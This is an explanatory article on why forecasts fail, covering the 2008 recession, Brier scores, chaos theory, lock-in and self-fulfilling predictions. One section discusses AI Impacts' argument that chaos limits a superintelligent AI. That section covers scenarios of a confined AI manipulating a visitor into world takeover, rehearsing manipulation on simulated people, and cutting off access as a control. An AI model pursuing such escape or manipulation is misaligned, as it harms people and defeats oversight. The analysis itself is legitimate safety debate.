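# Why forecasts of technology and the economy fail

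## What counts as a failed forecast, and the kinds of unpredictability

Forecasting means saying what will happen, or how likely it is, before anyone knows the outcome. Central banks forecast growth and inflation, investors forecast prices, and engineers and AI researchers forecast what machines will be able to do. Many of these forecasts miss by wide margins, and scholars disagree about why. Some think economies and technologies are inherently hard to predict, while others think forecasters use poor methods or overlook evidence they already have. Both groups cite the 2008 financial crisis as evidence for their view.

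### The forecasts of 2006 to 2008

In October 2007 the research staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, forecast that the American economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. It shrank by 3.3%. Potter (2011), an economist at the bank, calculated in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* that, based on forecasters' errors between 1986 and 2006, growth should have landed between 1.3% and 3.9% about 70% of the time. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people. Private forecasters did about as badly, but the staff's inflation forecasts were no further off than usual. Part of the error on growth showed up only later, because the first official estimates for 2008 were mildly negative and statisticians revised them down over the next three years. Potter thinks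 unemployment may be the better test because its figures hardly change after publication.

In 2007 a recession was known to be possible, but nearly everyone failed to foresee how deep it would be. At a central bankers' symposium that year, the economist Martin Feldstein described how mortgage defaults could snowball and leave banks insolvent. Labonte (2007), in *Would a Housing Crash Cause a Recession?*, a briefing for the US Congress, reported that many observers feared a recession.

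According to a story the physicist and economist J. Doyne Farmer tells in *New Scientist* (Lewton, 2024), economists at the New York Fed grew worried about the housing market in 2006 and used their best model to work out what a 20% fall in house prices would do. They found it would do little. House prices then fell by almost exactly that amount. Details of the story vary, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics from the Bottom Up* attributes the exercise only to "the Fed". A simulation from a year later, at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, supports the substance. In a speech the Board published in August 2007, Frederic Mishkin, then a governor, gave its main model's results for a 20% fall spread over 2007 and 2008. Output ended up half a percent below its normal path after three years, or 1.5% below if housing affected spending more strongly than the model assumed.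 With the best possible interest-rate policy, the loss shrank to between a quarter and a half of one percent. Mishkin added that the model left some channels out and that following such models blindly was dangerous.

One of the missing channels was bank lending. Farmer told Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* that a few people, such as Robert Shiller, had expected the housing bubble to burst, but almost nobody had expected the side effects. He said institutions all over the world held securities backed by American mortgages and stopped lending to ordinary businesses when those securities lost their value.

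Farmer's story concerns a conditional forecast, a statement of what will follow if something else happens first. An unconditional forecast also includes how likely that first event is, and either part can be wrong on its own. Econlib (2013) discusses an analysis by the investment bank Lehman Brothers that estimated losses on risky mortgages for several paths of house prices. The estimated losses were about right for the fall that came, but the analysts gave the paths the wrong probabilities. The official stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage financiers, failed in both ways. According to Frame, Gerardi and Willen, the regulator never updated the model's parameters and chose too mild a fall in house prices.

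This distinction affects what we can fairly expect of a forecaster. When the economist David Andolfatto objected to Potter's self-criticism, Potter granted that the exact timing of a recession is difficult to predict. But very few economists at government agencies and large banks had foreseen how deep a recession would be if one came, and Potter did not think that was excusable in the same way.

### Errors, probabilities and scores

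A point forecast gives a single value, such as growth of 2.6%. A probability forecast gives the probabilities of possible outcomes, such as a 10% chance of a recession next year. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it applies to, and errors generally grow with the horizon.

Almost every point forecast misses by something, so it is more useful to judge a forecast by whether it beats a naive one, made by a simple rule such as "no change". *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Makridakis and Taleb, 2009) gives results for 4,004 data series, most of them from economics, finance and business. Assuming that the latest value would persist produced an average error of 11.7% one period ahead and 24.6% eighteen periods ahead. A method that extends the recent trend but lets it fade reduced these errors to 8.7% and 19.2%. A much more sophisticated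 statistical technique did slightly worse than the fading trend on average. The 19.2% error, though large, was close to the best that anyone achieved on these data.

Irreducible error is the error that would remain even for the best possible forecaster with the information available at the time. For example, the best point forecast for ten tosses of a fair coin is five heads, but it is exactly right only 24.6% of the time. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about three times in four without having made a mistake.

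Probability forecasts need a different test, because a single outcome seldom settles whether a probability was right. Suppose one forecaster always gives a recession a 10% chance and another always gives it 30%. A common way to compare them is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all forecasts, with the outcome counted as 1 if the recession comes and 0 if it does not.

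| What happens | Score for "10%" | Score for "30%" |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast, no recession | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| One forecast, recession | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 100 forecasts, 10 recessions | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 forecasts, 30 recessions | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If the record covers only one year and a recession comes, the 30% forecaster wins, even if 10% was the correct figure. Over a hundred forecasts, luck mostly averages out, and the forecaster closer to the true frequency gets the lower score. Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that things given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Even the winner in the third row scores 0.09 rather than zero, which is the irreducible error for someone who can't tell which years are more likely to bring a recession. Luck averages out only if the hundred cases are fairly independent. Forecasts for a hundred countries in 2008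 would be closer to one case than a hundred, because the crisis hit so many of them together.

The less probable a forecaster considered an event, the more its occurrence counts against the forecast. Until the autumn of 2008, the New York Fed's staff gave a recession as deep as the real one a chance of no more than 15%, so the outcome was a surprise but hardly refuted their forecast. The unemployment error was much less probable. Potter reckoned that it would lie six standard deviations out if errors followed a normal curve with the spread of the calm years before. Under that curve, a miss that large should happen about twice in a billion tries, so one is enough to reject the curve, and Potter himself called the assumption erroneous. Repeated misses in the same direction also count against a forecaster. According to Financial Advisor's summary of research by Lansing and Pyle, the Fed's policymakers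 missed the start of the recession and then repeatedly overpredicted the speed of the recovery.

### Chance and ignorance

The irreducible error depends on both the event and the information available to the forecaster, and it shrinks as that information grows. Makridakis and Taleb found that it rained in Amsterdam on 50.6% of days between 1971 and 2008. A forecaster who announces a 50.6% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but about as useful as a coin toss. Predicting that today will be like yesterday is right 69.4% of the time. Basing the probability of rain on yesterday's weather lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.21.

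An event can be unpredictable because of chance or ignorance, depending on whether more information could have settled it beforehand. For some events, it seems that no information could. On the standard reading of quantum physics, nothing measurable beforehand determines when a radioactive atom will decay, so its timing is a matter of chance in the strict sense. Far more often, the causes exist but people do not know them, or finding them would take more resources than anyone will commit. These events are unpredictable because of ignorance, even if they look random.

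Roulette shows that what looks like chance can be ignorance. In the 1970s Farmer and his friends reasoned that the ball's path follows from its position, its speed and the forces on it. The croupier leaves 10 to 15 seconds between spinning the ball and closing the bets. Farmer told Rand (2024) that in that time one player pressed a switch with a big toe each time the ball passed a fixed point, a computer hidden in the shoe calculated the ball's speed and likely resting place, and a second player placed the bets. By Farmer's account they beat the house by about 20%. They removed only some of the uncertainty, but enough to turn a losing game into a winning one. In a 2016 talk, reported in the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Limits to prediction in economics and elsewhere*, Farmer used "ignorance" to cover measurement errors as well as gaps in understanding.

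The failure to forecast the 2008 crisis may have been due to chance or to ignorance. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston argued that nobody could have been expected to identify the bubble, since theory gives little guidance on the correct level of house prices. Naked Capitalism's *Boston Fed's New Excuse for Missing the Housing Bubble* (2010) scorned this defence, and Potter's 2019 speech *Models only get you so far* referred to "numerous signals" available before 2008. The Harvard economist Robert Barro, who sat on a panel of advisers to the New York Fed, noticed that American share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went through depressions. Once the staff's calculation took this into account, the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one rose to about 50%. The share prices were public, which supports Potter's view at least on the depth of the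 recession, where some of the uncertainty was ignorance that forecasters could easily have remedied. The calculation does not address the harder question of whether anyone could have said in 2006 when house prices would turn.

### Intrinsic, instance and extrinsic unpredictability

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon classify unpredictability differently, by what happens to the probabilities. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, they illustrate three kinds with dice. Intrinsic unpredictability is the randomness of a fair die, for which a player can calculate every probability in advance. For example, the chance of three sixes in a row is 1 in 216. Instance unpredictability concerns the timing of rare outcomes. Ten sixes in a row should come up about once in 60 million attempts, so with enough players it will happen to somebody, but no one can say when. Extrinsic unpredictability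 arises when the probabilities change without the player knowing, as when a cheat hides a magnet that favours sixes and switches it on for some throws. The player's calculations, though correct for a fair die, are wrong for those throws.

The formal definitions are in Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*. A quantity is intrinsically unpredictable, relative to a body of information, if that information leaves its probability distribution unchanged:

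D(x now | past information) = D(x now)

A quantity is instance unpredictable if extreme values of unknown size and timing are too probable to ignore. Share prices behave this way. Makridakis and Taleb counted 184 days between 1900 and 2007 on which the Dow Jones index moved by more than four standard deviations, whereas a normal distribution would give about two. A quantity is extrinsically unpredictable if its distribution shifts in a way that nobody could anticipate.

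Intrinsic unpredictability depends on what the forecaster knows, so it is not the same as chance. A die obeys mechanics just as a roulette ball does, and its throws are intrinsically unpredictable only relative to what gamblers normally know. Hendry and Mizon think that few economic quantities would remain intrinsically unpredictable to someone with all the information there is.

The practical difference between a rare draw and a shifted distribution appears on the next throw. Whatever the shape of a distribution with a finite spread, a value ten or more standard deviations from the average has a chance of at most 1 in 100, so two independent ones in a row have at most 1 in 10,000. After a shift in the average, by contrast, one "impossible" value follows another, because they are all ordinary by the new standard. The average age at death has risen from around 40 to around 80 over the centuries,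 and today's deaths at 80 are no freak draws from the medieval distribution. Economists can often explain such a shift once it has happened, which is of no help to the person who had to forecast it. (The mathematics of these shifts belongs with "Changes in the underlying process and discoveries nobody can foresee".)

In the Oxford Martin School article, Hendry and Mizon attribute the forecasting failures of the crisis almost entirely to unanticipated shifts. Their technical paper is more careful and also names instance unpredictability. An experiment by two New York Fed economists, Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, suggests that this caution is right. They fitted a standard model of the kind central banks use to data from the end of 1984 to the end of 2007, an unusually stable period. The model gave a fall in output like the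 real one much less than a 1 in 20 chance, and growth stayed outside the expected range for about a year. That looks like a shift, although the quarters of a recession depend on one another, so a run of bad quarters is weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. When Ng and Tambalotti kept the model but measured the size of economic shocks from 1954 onwards, the central forecast barely moved, but the recession now fell within the range, at its lower edge. Whether 2008 looked like a shift or a rare draw therefore depended on which years were used to measure the shocks.

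### Six explanations of 2008

If the crisis was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grew exponentially under fixed rules, then it arose from ordinary lending and house-buying, and no feasible measurement in 2006 would have let anyone predict its date. Another explanation is that people react to forecasts. Had people believed a forecast of collapse, it would have set off the selling early or prompted the authorities to prevent the collapse, much as the 2009 stress test made a deeper slump less likely by forcing banks to hold enough capital to survive one. A third explanation is informational efficiency, which means that prices already reflect what people know. In that case, anyone able to show in 2006 that houses would lose a fifth of their value would have acted on it, and prices would have dropped immediately. Hendry and Mizon argue that new kinds of mortgage finance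 changed the process itself by altering the link between house prices and the rest of the economy, so models fitted to earlier decades no longer described the economy. A related explanation is that inventions are unpredictable, so a forecaster writing before anyone had devised those mortgage securities could not have allowed for the damage they would do. The last explanation is that the forecasters were at fault. Potter thought their biggest failure was complacency after two decades in which stability had seemed easy to maintain.

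## Chaos and lock-in, or how small differences grow

The chaos explanation of the 2008 crisis draws on a theory that began in meteorology. Forecasters can use the theory to work out how far ahead they can predict a chaotic system and what they can still say about it beyond that point.

### Lorenz's rounding error

Around 1960 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was simulating an atmosphere of twelve variables on an early desk-sized computer. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) quotes his account of repeating part of a run to examine it more closely. He typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout, and the machine produced two months of weather quite unlike the original. The printout gave only three decimals, while the machine calculated with more, and the resulting difference doubled about every four days until the two runs no longer resembled each other. That rate fits his account,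 since rounding to three decimals causes an error of at most half a thousandth, which eleven doublings, or 44 days, would turn into about one whole unit.

Lorenz then looked for the simplest equations that behave this way and found a set of three, with no random terms, that describe a fluid heated from below. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) reports that almost all their solutions stay within fixed bounds without ever settling down or repeating, and that solutions that start almost together end up far apart.

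Lorenz also gave an argument about the real atmosphere that needs no equations. If the records contain two days that observers could not tell apart, the weather after them must eventually have differed, because weather does not repeat in a fixed cycle. No method that starts from the observations could therefore have been right both times. He concluded that precise forecasts of the distant future are impossible unless forecasters know present conditions exactly. His results did not show how distant that future was, and he thought it could be anything from a few days to a few centuries away.

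### The predictability limit

The answer depends on how fast errors grow. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows over a time t to roughly

error(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of a very small error grows over a long run. If λ is positive the system is chaotic, and if it is negative small errors die out. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ has until the time T at which δ₀ × e^(λT) reaches Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the formula in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues' review *Predictability*:

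T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the predictability limit. Because T depends on the logarithm of the initial error, better measurement extends it very little. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds the same time, 2.3/λ.

One example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population that grows when it is small and collapses when it is crowded. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Each step multiplies a small error by the size of 4−8x, which is close to 4 near the ends of the range and close to 0 in the middle. Over a long run, the error doubles per step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. An error of one millionth should therefore reach 0.1 after ln(100,000)/ln 2 steps, or about 17. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ln(1,000)/ln 2 steps, or about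 10.

| Step | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.583 | 0.511 | 0.071 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

In this run the gap passes 0.1 at step 18, slightly later than the average rate implies. Two steps later the values are at opposite ends of the range.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied the same reasoning to a frictionless pinball bouncing between three round posts, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. Because the posts are curved, a ball that arrives slightly off course leaves at a slightly wrong angle, which takes it further off course by the next post. With these dimensions, the error grows about fivefold at every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the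 radius of a post, so a ball aimed at the centre of the post might miss it altogether.

Quantum mechanics allows someone to aim an object as heavy as a pinball more precisely than an atom's width, the limit Heninger gives. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle alone would let someone aim an 80-gram ball to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But aiming ten million times more precisely increases the number of bounces that can be predicted only from 12 to about 22, so Heninger's main point still holds.

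### Weather and the two-week limit

Some statements about a chaotic system remain reliable beyond the predictability limit. Nobody can work out the logistic map's value at step 1,000 from a measured starting value, but over a long run its values average one half and fall below 0.1 about a fifth of the time. Similarly, a forecaster can say how often it rains in Amsterdam, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next spring.

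Before the limit, weather services can use ensemble forecasts to estimate probabilities. They run a model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. If 30 of 50 runs show rain on Saturday, they can announce a 60% chance. The runs stay similar for longer in some weeks than in others, so forecasters can use their spread to judge how far ahead to trust the model each time.

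The usual estimate of how far ahead the weather can be predicted is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging over an ensemble of forecasts extends useful skill to about 23 days.

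According to the formula for T, a forecaster can always gain more time by measuring better, though with ever more effort. This may not hold for the atmosphere, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features of one size to features twice as large, and that every halving of the size halves this time. Confining the initial error to ever smaller features then gains four days, then two, then one, and the total never exceeds eight however fine the measurements become. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, according to Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tiny disturbances grow quickly in areas of convection, spread out, and reach even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Today's forecasts have not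 yet reached this limit, because errors in measuring the atmosphere are still large enough to matter more, according to Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*.

AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be forecast. They learn from about 40 years of records how one state of the atmosphere follows another, instead of solving the equations of physics. Vonich and Hakim ran one of these models, GraphCast, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they adjusted the starting state in hindsight until the forecast matched the actual weather as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the dates, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and useful skill then lasted 27.5 days. They argue that no starting state should do this well if small errors spoiled every forecast after two weeks.

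The result is weaker than it looks, because the method needs the coming month's weather to find the right starting state and so can't be used in real time. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same adjusted states into a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults. Chaos may make such compensation easier, since a small change at the start has large effects later, and someone who knows the outcome can search for a change that leads to it.

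These models may also lack the atmosphere's sensitivity altogether. None of the AI models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They trained twelve networks of identical design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the complete data. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their errors. In the network trained on the complete data, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the toy atmosphere itself.

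Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the toy one because the hourly version reuses its own output 24 times as often, so its errors can compound. Still, both experiments suggest that leaving out detail may improve forecasts for someone who needs only the large patterns. The limit set by the atmosphere itself is still unknown.

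Models can also get long-run averages wrong. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year each. Some runs became numerically unstable, some drifted, and some lost the seasonal cycle.

### The search for chaos in economic data

In the 1980s several economists hoped that chaos would explain booms and slumps. Theorists such as Jean-Michel Grandmont had shown that fairly standard economic models could produce irregular cycles without outside shocks. If real economies worked like that, much of what forecasters treated as random would follow from fixed rules.

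Ordinary statistics can't distinguish chaos from randomness. Successive values of the logistic map, for example, are uncorrelated, like random numbers. But if you plot each value against the next, the points fall on a curve, whereas random numbers scatter across the whole plot. For systems with more variables, researchers generalise this plot by taking short runs of successive values and counting how many pairs of runs lie within a small distance of each other. The rate at which the count falls as they shrink the distance gives an estimate of the system's dimension, roughly the number of variables that drive it. As the runs get longer, the estimate levels off if a few variables generate the series and keeps rising if the series is noise.

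William Barnett and Ping Chen reported in 1988 that some measures of the American money supply passed this test for chaos. James Ramsey, Chera Sayers and Philip Rothman replied two years later that the finding disappeared once they allowed for the small number of observations. William Brock and Sayers (1988), in *Is the Business Cycle Characterized by Deterministic Chaos?*, found signs of nonlinear behaviour in several American series but no good evidence of chaos. Nonlinear behaviour is easy to confuse with chaos. A widely used test that Brock developed with W. Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman detects almost any departure from independent random draws, including a simple alternation between calm and turbulent periods.

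In *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos* (1997), Barnett and colleagues investigated why researchers kept disagreeing about whether economic data were nonlinear or chaotic. They sent ten simulated series to experts in five tests, without telling them how the series had been made. The tests differed in what they could detect, which helps explain how economists had reached opposite conclusions about real data.

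A larger obstacle is the shortage of data. A rule of thumb from the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle is that N observations cannot establish a dimension above about twice the base-10 logarithm of N. The quarterly American growth figures begin in 1947, so there are a little over 300, enough to establish a dimension of at most about five. Estimating a Lyapunov exponent takes far more data. The figures also contain measurement error, as the revisions to the 2008 figures showed, and the economy has changed over eight decades. A chaotic economy with dozens of interacting variables would therefore look just like a random one.

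Chaos with only a few variables is easier to argue against, because it would make short-range forecasts excellent. Anyone who knows the rule for the logistic map can predict it almost perfectly one or two steps ahead. Economic forecasts are poor from the start. In Makridakis and Taleb's comparison, the fading-trend method was already well off one period ahead, and its error only about doubled over the next seventeen periods, which does not look like a tiny error growing exponentially. Perhaps nobody has found the right rule, but more sophisticated methods did no better in that comparison. Share prices are a poor place to look for such a rule, since traders would exploit any simple pattern until it disappeared.

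The remaining possibility is chaos with many variables, which could plausibly arise when people keep adapting to one another. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (2002), Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer simulated two players of rock, paper, scissors who gradually shift towards the moves that have been winning. In some versions of the game, the players never settled into the expected pattern of choosing each move a third of the time. Each kept adapting to the other, and their strategies wandered chaotically.

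In *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Farmer extended this to randomly generated games with many possible moves. Play settled down under some conditions, but it tended to become chaotic when one player's gain was mostly the other's loss and the players had long memories. The chaos often involved so many variables that it was effectively random, and the payoffs alternated between quiet stretches and sudden bursts, much as financial markets do.

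These are simulations with particular learning rules, and other processes can produce the same bursts. They make chaos in economies plausible but don't show that it exists. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly argues that some chaos seems likely in markets because so many people interact, but that it is hard to prove. Chaos could explain why forecasters failed to predict when the 2008 crisis would come, though nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for the housing market. It is a weaker excuse for their failure to foresee how deep the recession might be, because public share prices carried information about that.

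### Lock-in

Small events can decide large outcomes even without chaos. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) described two new technologies, A and B, that become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

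Suppose each customer's preference for technology A or B is worth 10 points, and each previous adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each customer, like a running count of heads minus tails. Eventually chance gives one technology a lead of 11, which takes 121 customers on average (the square of 11). From then on, even customers who prefer the other technology choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. If adopters added nothing to a technology's value, the same random arrivals would leave each technology with about half the market.

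An observer who knows everyone's preferences and the value of each technology still can't predict which will win, because the winner depends on the order in which the first hundred or so customers choose. But the observer can be almost certain that one technology will take over. A forecast of how many people will own a video recorder may therefore be accurate even when a forecast of which format they will use is little better than a guess.

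A market with lock-in is hardest to forecast at the beginning, whereas a chaotic system is easiest to forecast just after someone has measured it and becomes harder to forecast further ahead. Once one side of the market has a decisive lead, forecasting is easy until something from outside the model, such as a better invention, disturbs that lead.

Arthur's model also allows the worse technology to win. Economists disagree about whether this happens in practice, and Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. Whoever is right, forecasters could not know in advance which of two equally good technologies would win.

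History runs only once, so it can't show whether another technology would have won with different early customers. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by running several copies of the same market. On their website, the Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

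Visitors who could not see the download counts provided a measure of each song's appeal. The most appealing songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the least appealing rarely did well, but the ranking of the rest varied a great deal. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs in appeal, but came first in one world and 40th in another. According to Watts, a song among the five most appealing had only a 50% chance of finishing among the five most downloaded.

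In the first round of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made the influence of other people stronger. Hits became bigger in the second round, and the results differed more from world to world. This is good evidence that social influence caused the unpredictability, because visitors were assigned to worlds at random and every world had the same songs.

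The result is less certain to apply to expensive technologies. The visitors were mostly young people choosing free songs, and a company buying machinery has more reason to study quality. But the company also often benefits directly when others buy the same kind of machinery, because spare parts and trained staff become easier to find, while a listener gains little from other people's downloads.

### The dispute over chaos and superintelligence

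Neither better measurement nor greater intelligence can extend forecasts of a chaotic system by much. Heninger and his co-author Aysja Johnson have used this to question how powerful a superintelligent AI could be. They challenge stories in which a confined AI says one carefully chosen sentence to a visitor and sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. AI Impacts argues that something in such a chain will depend on a chaotic system, and that no intelligence could know what happens after that.

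Three games illustrate the argument. In tic-tac-toe people already play perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess there is plenty of room to improve on the best humans, and machines have outplayed them since 1997. In the chaotic part of a pinball table there is little room to improve, because no one can predict the ball's path after a dozen bounces. Heninger suspects that some human behaviour is like pinball. He estimates that chaos among neurons typically multiplies an error in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. If so, an AI could not manipulate people by rehearsing conversations with simulated copies of them. This part of the argument is more speculative, and AI Impacts concedes that brains also behave non-chaotically and that much of what people do is plainly predictable.

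Critics reply that getting what you want does not require predicting everything. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is reliable, as Heninger's own article points out. People also correct their course as they go, and the logistic map shows how much that helps. Its value eventually comes close to 0.75, and if it landed there exactly, it would stay there. Someone who can measure the value to within a millionth at every step, and nudge it by up to six millionths, can keep it within two millionths of 0.75 indefinitely while predicting only one step ahead. Without the nudges, the same person can't predict the value beyond about 17 steps.

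Heninger's argument therefore applies to plans that can't be corrected along the way. It is much weaker against an AI that can keep observing the system it is trying to control and adjusting its actions. AI Impacts accepts that people might steer the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but notes that they would have to adjust their efforts daily. Cutting off an AI's access to a chaotic system would stop such adjustments, which gives some reason to expect its influence over that system to fade.

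Another objection is that the argument would also rule out things humans have already done. Humans live in the same chaotic world and still reached the Moon, because they found the predictable parts of the problem. The two sides are closer than they appear. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so people using narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger thinks this unlikely, since humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

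What remains in dispute is how much predictable structure people have so far overlooked, and chaos theory can't answer that.

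## How people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome

People often change their plans when they hear a forecast, and if enough of them do, the outcome changes too. A storm, by contrast, takes the same path whether or not anyone has forecast it. A forecast is called self-defeating if people's reactions make it false and self-fulfilling if they make it true.

### Morgenstern's paradox and Merton's bank run

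In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service sold business forecasts based on three curves, which tracked speculation, business and money. The economist Oskar Morgenstern spent time at Harvard and concluded that this kind of forecasting could not work. In a book published in Austria in 1928, he argued that the economy was too complex to follow regular patterns, and that any forecast many people accept sets off reactions that make it fail (Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014).

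Morgenstern compared the forecaster's position to a chase in a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover, and his enemy Professor Moriarty is chasing him. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go all the way to Dover, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and get off there too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy, where far more than two people are guessing at one another's moves.

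*The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, gives a business example. If people learn in May that a boom will last until December, they try to sell before December, and the boom ends early. If investors always sell a month before the announced end, any forecast of a future date will be wrong, and only a forecast that the boom is ending now would come true.

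In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, in which a sound bank fails because of a rumour that it will fail. In an invented example, a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash, plus loans that will eventually bring in $95 million, so it can pay everyone. But if it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only 70 cents for each dollar they would have brought in. If depositors withdraw $20 million, the bank has to sell loans that would have brought in $14.3 million. The remaining loans will bring in $80.7 million, which covers the $80 million it still owes. If depositors withdraw $22 million, the remaining loans will bring in slightly less than the bank owes, and every further withdrawal increases the shortfall.

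The forecast that this bank will survive and the forecast that it will fail are therefore each correct if people believe them. Merton pointed out that the people who spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right. The remedy is to change how people react. Once the American government insured deposits, people had little reason to run, and by Merton's count bank failures fell from more than 2,000 a year around the 1929 crash to about 28. Insurance may not explain the whole drop, since many weak banks had already closed and other banking laws changed at the same time.

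Some forecasters have worried that their forecasts could affect the economy. William Crum of the Harvard Economic Service recalled that in the summer of 1929 an assistant noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason for one in business conditions and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could do damage, so he left the warning out of the published report. The service's data give his story only mild support.

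Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends largely on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Forecasts addressed to trackers, such as depositors in a bank run, tend to fulfil themselves, while those addressed to hermits, such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam, tend to defeat themselves.

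### The fixed-point argument

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's article on election polls showed that Morgenstern's conclusion is too strong. All three researchers looked for a forecast that already allows for people's reaction to it.

Suppose farmers read an official forecast of the autumn price of wheat before deciding how much to plant. The higher the forecast, the more they plant, and the lower the price turns out to be:

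price = 120 − 0.5 × forecast

Suppose an official publishes a price forecast F, and farmers respond to it in a way that makes the actual price 120 − 0.5F. A forecast of 100 then produces a price of 70. If the official had published 70 instead, the price would have been 85. Each time the official replaces the forecast with the price it produced, farmers respond to the new forecast and the price changes again. A forecast of 80 would be correct, because setting the price equal to the forecast gives F = 120 − 0.5F, so 1.5F = 120 and F = 80.

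In general, at least one forecast will be correct even after people react to it, provided that two assumptions hold. The forecast and the outcome must both lie in a limited range, say from 0 to 120, and the outcome must be a continuous function of the forecast, which means that it never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. If R(F) is the outcome when the forecaster publishes F, then the gap R(F) − F can't be negative at a forecast of 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it can't be positive at a forecast of 120, because no outcome lies above 120. Since the gap is continuous, it must be zero at some forecast from 0 to 120, and that forecast is correct. If the forecast consists of several numbers, such as the prices of many goods, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

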